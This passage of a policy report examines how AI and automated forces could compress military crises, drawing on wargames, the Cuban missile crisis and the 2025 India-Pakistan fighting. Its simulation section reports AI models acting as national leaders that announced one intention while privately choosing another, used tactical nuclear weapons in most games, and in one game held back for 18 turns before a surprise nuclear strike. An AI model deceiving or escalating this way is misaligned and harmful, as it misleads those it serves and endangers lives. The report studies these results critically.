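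| Hours | Gap with a one-hour delay | Gap with a four-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −100 |
| 6 | −1 | −150 |
| 14 | 0 | 204 |
| 21 | 0 | −287 |

With the four-hour delay, the gap has closed after two hours, but the leaders don't know this and continue correcting until hour six.

This process is stable only if the delay is shorter than about 3.1 hours. If the forces carried out corrections twice as fast, *k* would be 1 per hour and the limit would fall to about 1.6 hours. Speeding up action while reports stay slow can therefore make a stable process unstable. Gentler corrections raise the limit, so a four-hour delay is safe when *k* is 0.25 per hour, although the gap takes longer to close.

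The equation illustrates the effect of delay but does not model how governments behave. Governments do not respond in fixed proportion to the last report. They may know that it is old and wait for a newer one, and their opponent is also reacting.

### A wargame with automated forces

Evidence about military systems comes mostly from games. In a wargame RAND ran for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

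The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal how committed they were. This could be an effective threat, because the opponent knows that an attack may bring an automatic reply. But leaders may then hand over control early in a crisis, when they still have time to think, and find that they have little time later. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to calm things down. If an opponent pulled its ships back to reduce tension, the automated forces might treat this as preparation for an attack.

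RAND presented the work as exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. A single wargame can show how a spiral might happen, but not how likely it is. The result also depends on the rules for the imaginary systems' behavior, which the designers had to choose without seeing such systems fight each other.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the King's College London simulation in which models attempted deception. It studied AI models as leaders instead of as weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played the leader of a fictional nuclear power. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

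In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait for the other's move. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a side's action with a more extreme one, and only that side knew this had happened.

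At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for battlefield use) in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The most peaceful action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all actions.

Nine games had no deadline within the story, though they ended after 40 turns at most. The other 12 had an explicit deadline, which changed the results a great deal. The table excludes games that models played against themselves.

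| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The furthest it went in a typical game rose from nuclear posturing to threatening a strategic nuclear attack. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted that it would use only conventional forces.

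All-out nuclear war happened three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the accident rule raised a less extreme choice to the maximum.

These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to reason, so the experiment tested the effect of an approaching deadline rather than of rushed decisions. The way the games ended probably matters too, because an opponent could respond to nuclear use on any turn but the last. Real leaders would still face the consequences after a deadline had passed.

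Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. Each deadline was also part of a particular story, such as the survival of a regime, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The rules may also have encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, suggest that such features could explain much of the result. They ran three small tests of a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models avoided war in the first two, even though one side had new tactical nuclear weapons in the second. In the third, League and Dawson told that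 side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson ran each test only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves instead of having them pick from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the format of the moves separately. Until someone runs these tests, it seems unwise to treat a 95% rate of nuclear use as a property of the models. But governments would probably give an AI adviser a goal, so the third test may be the most relevant to real use.

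### Reasons to doubt a flash war

Software can decide in a fraction of a second, but a Tomahawk cruise missile needs more than an hour to fly 1,000 kilometres. If each side waited for the other's missiles to land before responding, ten rounds would take most of a day, and leaders would have many chances to intervene. Only cyberattacks, jamming and fighting at very short range could happen as fast as the naval example.

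This objection is weaker if systems respond to a launch instead of an impact. Both sides could then fire within a minute or so, long before anything exploded. Flight time would delay the damage, but nobody could call back ballistic missiles.

A stronger objection is that leaders can usually wait. An exchange between drones does not force a president to act, and losing machines is easier to tolerate than losing people. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump approved air strikes, then called them off the same evening. He would not have had that chance if an automated system had been under orders to retaliate, so the objection holds only as long as governments do not automate retaliation.

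Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that a government's willingness to use a faster but less reliable AI system depends on its confidence in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government confident of this ability gains little from reacting a few minutes sooner, so it has little reason to accept a less reliable system. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to take the risk. Horowitz thinks that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation than the United States.

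Military practice supports the same conclusion. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, and they test new systems for both. War plans already allow for a rapid defeat in conventional fighting, so faster fighting need not catch nuclear planners unprepared.

Horowitz also sets out the opposing case. Leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours may fear having no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They could respond by planning to launch on warning or by pre-delegating authority. Autocrats, who often distrust their own officers, may have a separate motive for automation because software cannot disobey. That motive could persist even if their nuclear forces were perfectly safe.

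Horowitz expects the greatest danger early on, when a system is new and people overestimate its reliability. Later, for example after accidents, they may trust it too little and miss warnings that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust should come closer to the system's real performance.

Horowitz says there is not yet empirical evidence to settle the dispute, because militaries have only begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems. The argument about second strikes is still persuasive, since it explains why some governments would refuse a faster system even if a rival had one. But it depends on what leaders believe about their forces, and those beliefs could change during a crisis.

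AI-assisted surveillance might change it, although Horowitz doubts that tracking would be enough to destroy an opponent's forces. An attacker who finds a mobile missile launcher must still pass on its position, fire at it and wait for the weapon to arrive. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would be 20 kilometres away after half an hour. The attacker would have to hit nearly every launcher at once, while the defender tried to hide them.

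### Spillover into nuclear systems

Cyber conflict could undermine confidence more quickly, because no weapon has to fly to a target. Horowitz notes that some countries use the same command systems for nuclear and conventional forces, which could put the nuclear forces at risk even in a purely conventional war. The US regional and North American missile warning systems similarly share some ground stations.

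Suppose an automated cyber operation meant to blind an opponent's regional air defences disables a ground station that also handles nuclear warning. The attacker may see this as a limited success in a conventional war, but the defender has lost part of its view of incoming missiles and can't tell whether a nuclear strike will follow. The defender may decide within minutes whether to put bombers on alert, but finding out who disabled the station and why could take weeks.

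The attack could also make a false alarm harder to dismiss. Officers in 1979 and 1980 recognised false warnings partly by checking them against other sensors. A cyberattack that disabled some of those sensors would remove that check just as the war made a real attack more plausible. And if it cut communications with the submarines, leaders might feel they couldn't wait.

An attacker might not know that a system had a nuclear role, and software that chose its own targets would be even less likely to detect that role unless someone had specified what to avoid. Malware can also spread beyond its intended target, as NotPetya did. No publicly known cyberattack has disabled a nuclear-armed state's warning system during a crisis, so the likelihood of one doing so is hard to estimate. This is still a more plausible route to disaster than a war fought entirely by machines, because it requires only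 one fast attack and a few frightened people who have to decide how to respond before they can find out what happened.

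## Managing a crisis that runs at several speeds

In October 1962, American and Soviet leaders took thirteen days to settle a nuclear crisis, and they sometimes waited half a day for each other's messages. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought with drones and missiles for four days before two generals agreed by telephone to stop. These crises give some idea of when extra time helps and which channels are fast enough.

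### Thirteen days in 1962

President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962, had chosen a naval blockade by 21 October and announced it the next day. In an interview that December, he said that about 15 people had debated for five or six days and had often changed their minds (American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*, 1962). He did not think they would have chosen "as prudently as we finally did" if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours.

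He did not say what they would have chosen, but it was probably an air strike. White House recordings show him leaning towards one on the first day. The introduction to a JFK Library forum describes Defence Secretary Robert McNamara as an early supporter of an air attack who quickly changed his mind. The members of Congress whom Kennedy briefed on 22 October are a rough comparison, because they saw the evidence but had not taken part in the debate. Several suggested a different course, and Kennedy thought they would probably have come to agree with his after five days of discussion.

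Time to debate does not guarantee a good decision. Kennedy pointed out that his advisers had also been unanimous in 1961, when they supported an invasion of Cuba by exiles. The CIA had been planning the invasion for about a year, and it was a disaster.

The political scientist Alexander George points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* that Kennedy could deliberate partly because an American spy plane had found the missiles before they were ready to fire. Soviet leaders also did not know about the discovery, so nobody was pressing for an answer. The blockade then gained more time, since ships take days to cross the Atlantic. An article in The New York Review of Books describes the blockade as a way to let both sides reconsider. Kennedy also valued it as a minimum step that he could follow with stronger ones. However, the delay also let Soviet crews continue preparing the missiles.

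The delays in communication were more dangerous. Official messages typically took six hours to deliver, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*. The Americans needed more than 12 hours to process a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). An average adult could have read it in about 13 minutes. Before Washington had drafted a reply, a second message arrived with tougher terms, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess why the two contradicted each other. Officials also used unofficial messengers, such as television correspondents, who were faster but might not speak for their leaders.

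The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis were not long enough for the Americans to correct one important mistake. The Joint Chiefs of Staff believed that the Soviet nuclear warheads had not yet arrived in Cuba when, at 4 p.m. on 27 October, they recommended attacking within 36 hours, starting with 1,080 sorties on the first day. According to Time, 162 warheads were already there, which the Americans learned only 30 years later. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles the morning after the chiefs' recommendation. McNamara later questioned whether anyone can manage a crisis, according to an essay from the National Security Archive (2024).

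### Four days in 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and 15 days after the attack India struck nine sites in Pakistani-controlled territory. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs what followed. Pakistan apparently sent drones into India on the night of 7 May, and India attacked air-defence radars the next morning. Because Pakistan publicly denied its drone attack, many Pakistanis saw the Indian reply as new aggression. The fighting peaked on the night of 9 May, when India struck at least eleven sites and Pakistan fired ballistic missiles.

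The table gives the main steps towards the ceasefire in Indian time. Some are approximate, because governments announced calls only afterwards.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 May, 21:30 | US Vice President JD Vance calls India's prime minister to warn of escalation |
| 10 May, 03:00 | India hits Nur Khan, an airbase near Pakistan's capital |
| 08:00 | Reuters reports that Pakistan has called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons |
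| By 08:30 | US Secretary of State Marco Rubio speaks to Pakistan's army chief |
| 09:15 | Pakistan's director-general of military operations calls his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
| 11:00 | Pakistan's defence minister says there is no nuclear meeting |
| By 11:30 | Rubio speaks to India's foreign minister |
| 13:15 | The two directors-general talk briefly |
| 15:30 | They agree on a ceasefire |

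The military hotline connected the right people, but they took four hours to start talking and another two and a quarter hours to agree. Indian officials say their general was in meetings. The Stimson Center thinks the government was probably deciding what he should say, in which case a better hotline would not have helped.

Other direct channels contributed less. The foreign ministries' hotline was already "near-defunct" in 2024, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2024). Pakistan appointed a national security adviser a week before the fighting, which reopened a dormant channel to his Indian counterpart. But Pakistan's military said the two never spoke directly.

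American officials could reach both governments, but they were slow to act. On 8 May Vance called the conflict "none of our business". He changed course the next day, nearly three days into the fighting, after seeing alarming intelligence. The heaviest attacks came hours after his phone call. Pakistan credits American diplomacy with the ceasefire, while India says the two countries agreed on it themselves. Both accounts could be partly right, since Rubio reportedly passed on Pakistan's willingness to stop and India insisted on settling the matter over the military line.

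For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 experts and former officials from both countries and concluded that the two militaries had used the hotline throughout the crisis. However, The Independent reported that the top commanders first spoke on 10 May. More junior officers may have used the line before then.

The hotline was fast enough because the fighting was fairly slow. A rough measure is

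rounds before a stop = time needed to arrange a stop ÷ time per round

The exchanges came about half a day apart, so the six and a quarter hours between the first call and the ceasefire were long enough for only half an exchange. If each side had replied within 15 minutes, there would have been time for 25 exchanges.

In a Reuters interview carried by The Express Tribune, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior officer, said outsiders would have much less time to intervene in the next crisis. An opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus argues that AI-supported surveillance had already reduced the time for deliberation in 2025, but gives no timings. New weapons could shorten the rounds whether or not AI shortened them in 2025.

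### Slowing the fast process

Governments can reduce the number of rounds by making each one longer. A futures exchange did this in the 2010 crash when its software paused trading in one contract, the E-mini, for five seconds. A navy can build such a pause only into its own systems. For example, its ships might jam or fire automatically twice, then need a person's approval for any further action.

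An opponent who learned of this limit could provoke the first two responses and attack during the pause. Allowing the ship to shoot down missiles already in flight during the pause would remove much of that danger. The pause would then apply only to attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft, where the navy would risk losing the chance to fire first. Rivals could agree to install the same pause, but neither could easily check the other's software.

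Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a minimum review time of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships. It would exclude systems that intercept rockets, shells and missiles, and commanders could waive it when necessary.

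The five-second figure comes from two kinds of research and falls between the limits they found. In studies of automated cars, drivers needed at least about three seconds to gain even a minimal understanding of the situation, and extra time helped until about seven. In research on identifying targets in combat, delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

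Neither limit transfers well to approving a strike. A driver has to understand a road in plain view, whereas an officer may need to know whether a radio signal comes from the boat in a satellite image. The ten-second result concerns old data, which is not a problem for an officer who waits ten seconds while the screen keeps updating. The study therefore gives little reason to keep the review short.

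The proposal also cites the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, and puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds. According to the British inquiry's summary, the operators had about a minute to decide, but this did not help them without better information. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that five seconds would not have solved the problem.

Five seconds may be enough to notice an obvious error, such as a target in the wrong country, but not to check the evidence. The rule also doesn't require anyone to spend that time reviewing the decision, so an officer could approve at once and wait for the five seconds to pass.

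A longer minimum would often add little risk. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers about 100 metres in five seconds and 1.2 kilometres in a minute. If it is 20 kilometres away, a commander has time to wait the full minute. A building does not move. The proposal allows commanders to require more time, but a legal minimum can easily become the normal practice. Separate minimums for missiles, vehicles and buildings would reduce that risk, though officers would first have to classify the target correctly.

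Militaries could also limit automation to actions they can undo or stop, as network defenders do when they automatically isolate a laptop. A ship's software could be allowed to jam a drone, because jamming can be stopped at any moment, but not to fire a shell, which can't be recalled. This limits the damage from a false alarm but doesn't prevent escalation, because the other side's software may classify jamming as the start of an attack.

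### Speeding up the slow one

Some slow steps improve a decision and others only delay it. Kennedy's five days of debate changed people's minds, but the 12 hours spent processing Khrushchev's letter probably added nothing. In the December interview, Kennedy complained that a reply to a Soviet note from 1961 had taken "many weeks" because the State Department had to coordinate it with Britain, France and West Germany. He sometimes telephoned officials to speed up paperwork.

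The Washington–Moscow hotline was created to reduce delays in sending messages. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2024) traces it to an American working paper of December 1962, which warned how easily governments misread each other in a crisis. The two countries signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and the first link was a telegraph line through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* quotes the American view that leaders should keep the hotline for emergencies, such as a military crisis developing too fast for normal consultation.

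A teleprinter running at 60 words a minute, a common speed at the time, would have taken 50 minutes to send a 3,000-word letter. Translators and advisers would still have needed time to work on it. Writing is slower than speech, but it gives leaders an exact text and time to consider their reply. A written message also arrives even if the other leader is asleep or unwilling to talk.

A call can go unanswered, as Pakistan's did at 09:15. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. Governments could agree that a duty officer will always acknowledge a message within a few minutes, even if the answer comes later. The caller would then know that the message had got through, and neither side would be forced to negotiate.

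Distrust is harder to remedy. McClafferty notes that India and Pakistan have each feared that the other might use the hotline to deceive them, and that they stopped using it in some earlier crises. A promise to stop is easy to send, even for a government planning another attack. It is more convincing when the sender also does something the other side can check, such as moving aircraft back from the border.

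Routine use of a hotline may help to build trust. In Open's *The All-Weather Hotline*, Anil Bhatt, a former Indian director-general of military operations, describes the line to Pakistan as "not defined in books, but effective in practice". India has no equivalent arrangement with China, whose military is structured differently, and the two sides need interpreters.

Risk-reduction centres make such contact permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open one in each capital, with staff on duty around the clock to exchange notices of missile tests and other military activity. Advance notice can prevent a false alarm. It might have helped American officers in March 1980 recognise more quickly that the Soviet launch that appeared to threaten Alaska and Oregon was a training exercise.

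The notice must also reach the person watching the screen. Norway told Russia and other countries about a scientific rocket weeks before launching it in January 1995, but the warning did not reach the Russian radar crew. They reported a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. The centres cost little compared with weapons, but someone has to keep every step of the warning process working during years when nothing happens.

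### Deciding beforehand

Governments can save even more time by deciding before the crisis. Rules of engagement, for example, set out when commanders may use force without asking. In the invented incident at the start of this report, the duty officer chose jamming at 14:09 but waited three minutes for permission, and the drone reached the fuel tanks at 14:10. If a standing rule had allowed jamming, the jammer could have come on at 14:10, at best just in time.

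A rule agreed in advance can apply to a case that the people who made it did not foresee. On 23 October 1962, Kennedy's advisers agreed that if a missile from Cuba shot down an American spy plane, US aircraft would attack the launch site. On 27 October, Soviet officers shot one down without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Kennedy decided not to carry out the plan. An automatic attack would have punished Soviet leaders for something they had not ordered, the day before they agreed to withdraw the missiles.

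Sanctions are safer to prepare because a government still has to trigger them and can lift them later. Western governments had measures against Russia ready before the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the Iran deal's snapback procedure went further by deciding the outcome in advance. But a target government that knows which sanctions are planned can move its money first, or it may decide that acting is worth the penalty.

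Pre-delegating nuclear launch authority carries a far greater risk. Horowitz notes that accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system differ and that the Soviet Union may never have fully deployed it. If it worked as most accounts describe, a false signal combined with a broken communication line could have caused it to pass launch authority to local commanders as if the leadership had been destroyed. Requiring several independent signs of an attack lowers this risk but makes the system more likely to fail in a real attack.

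In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy feared that an officer might start a nuclear war and had nuclear missiles disarmed so that an order to fire would have to come from the White House, according to The New York Review of Books. This made an unauthorised launch less likely but would have slowed retaliation if the White House had been destroyed.

Some strategists see automation as a way to make threats credible. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes a hypothetical version of the 1962 blockade, which it attributes to Horowitz, where American ships automatically fire at any vessel that crosses the line. If Soviet leaders had believed this, they would have known that crossing would start a battle. But the United States would have had to convince them that the ships really would fire automatically, and a fault could have started a battle even if no vessel crossed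 the line.

The real blockade was more flexible. On 25 October the US Navy let a Soviet tanker through after confirming by radio that it carried only oil. Fully automatic ships could have done the same only if someone had thought of that exception beforehand. Advance decisions therefore work best when the action does limited harm, such as jamming or closing a port, and leaders can still cancel it.

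### Agreeing on conduct

Rivals can also agree on how their forces will behave when they meet. During the Cold War, American and Soviet ships often followed each other closely, and aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments promised to keep their ships well clear of each other and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. They also agreed on signals for explaining manoeuvres, and their naval officers met every year to discuss incidents.

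Such rules save time during an encounter because a captain has fewer actions to interpret. If both navies normally keep their guns pointed away, a gun turning towards a ship is a clearer warning. The yearly meetings let officers deal with complaints after tempers had cooled. Horowitz thinks the agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, but only mildly. Each navy had to give up some ways of intimidating the other, and nothing physically prevented a captain from breaking the rules.

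Horowitz proposes a similar agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, which could build on existing US–Chinese talks about encounters at sea. Governments would share information about the systems they deploy and notify each other of accidents. The main difficulty is that nobody can tell how autonomous a machine is by looking at it. It is also hard to prove that a software fault was an accident, and explaining the fault might reveal military secrets. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

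Rules about visible behaviour would avoid part of this problem. Two navies could agree that no drone, whether flown by a person or a program, will come within 500 metres of the other's ships, and radar could show whether one had. The rule would need a definite figure because a program can't apply a term like "well clear" until someone defines it. In the earlier example of a flash war, such a rule would have kept the patrol drone far enough away that the ship had no reason to jam it. A navy could exploit the rule by sending drones to 501 metres, but this would still be easier to interpret than an approach with no known limit.

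India and Pakistan have shown that an agreement can hold during fighting. In 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and McClafferty found that neither side directly hit a protected site in 2025. But India did strike Nur Khan, an air base that the agreement did not cover and that lies close to the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. India says it was not aiming at nuclear facilities, but a Pakistani officer hearing the explosions could not have known that. Adding a list of command posts to the agreement would close this gap, although a government may not want to tell its rival where they are.

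### Four questions about a warning

Even with good rules and channels, leaders still have to decide what to do when a warning arrives. In RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, Dennis Phua argues that AI may shorten the time for this by producing warnings faster than people can understand them. Leaders often take precautions before they know what a warning means, and a rival may see those precautions as preparations for war. Phua recommends asking four questions before responding:

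- Is the response visible to others?
- Can the government reverse it if later information changes the assessment?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
- Does it narrow future options before anyone understands the situation well enough?

Suppose that at 06:00 an AI system warns that a neighbouring state may be about to seize a disputed island, because twelve of its landing ships have begun loading vehicles. The neighbour has announced an exercise for the following week, which would also explain the loading. Its ships could not reach the island before 18:00, and the defending navy's destroyers would need seven hours to get there.

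| Response | Visible? | Reversible? | Creates commitments? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have analysts check the original images | No | Yes | No | No |
| Call destroyer crews back to their ships | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
| Ask the neighbour about the ships over a hotline | To the neighbour | No, but the harm is small | No | Slightly, because it reveals what the sensors can detect |
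| Send the destroyers | Yes | Yes, until they meet the other fleet | Some, because turning back may look weak | Somewhat |
| Publicly promise to defend the island | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| Let the destroyers fire automatically at landing ships | Perhaps not until they fire | Only until they fire | Yes | Yes |

The answers suggest starting with the images and the crews, then using the hotline. The destroyers can wait, but not indefinitely:

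latest time to send them = 18:00 − 7 hours = 11:00

The government therefore has five hours to find out more without losing the chance to defend the island. If the neighbour has given no convincing explanation by 11:00, sending the destroyers is reasonable even though it is visible. The navy can tell the neighbour where the destroyers are going and order their captains to keep away from the landing ships. The public promise can wait until diplomacy has had more time. Automatic fire should stay limited to incoming missiles, because an attack on the landing ships would start a war that the warning alone does not justify.

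Faster AI helps in this case only if the government uses the extra time to check the warning. A warning at 05:00 would give it six hours. But if its plans required the destroyers to sail as soon as any warning arrived, the earlier warning would only bring the confrontation forward by an hour.

None of Phua's questions covers the risks of waiting, although Phua acknowledges that delay is sometimes too dangerous. If the landing ships could arrive in seven hours instead of twelve, the destroyers would have to leave at once, whatever the answers in the table. Visibility can also be an advantage, because a neighbour who sees the destroyers coming may call off the landing.

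Recalling crews to a naval base may alert a rival, because satellites can photograph the full car parks and the rival's AI may flag them as a sign of war. As surveillance improves, governments will be able to take fewer precautions unnoticed. Explaining a precaution over the hotline may then be safer than hoping nobody sees it.

A crew with 17 seconds to stop a missile has no time to consider these questions. The officials who decide what the ship may do automatically can consider them months earlier and test the answers in exercises.
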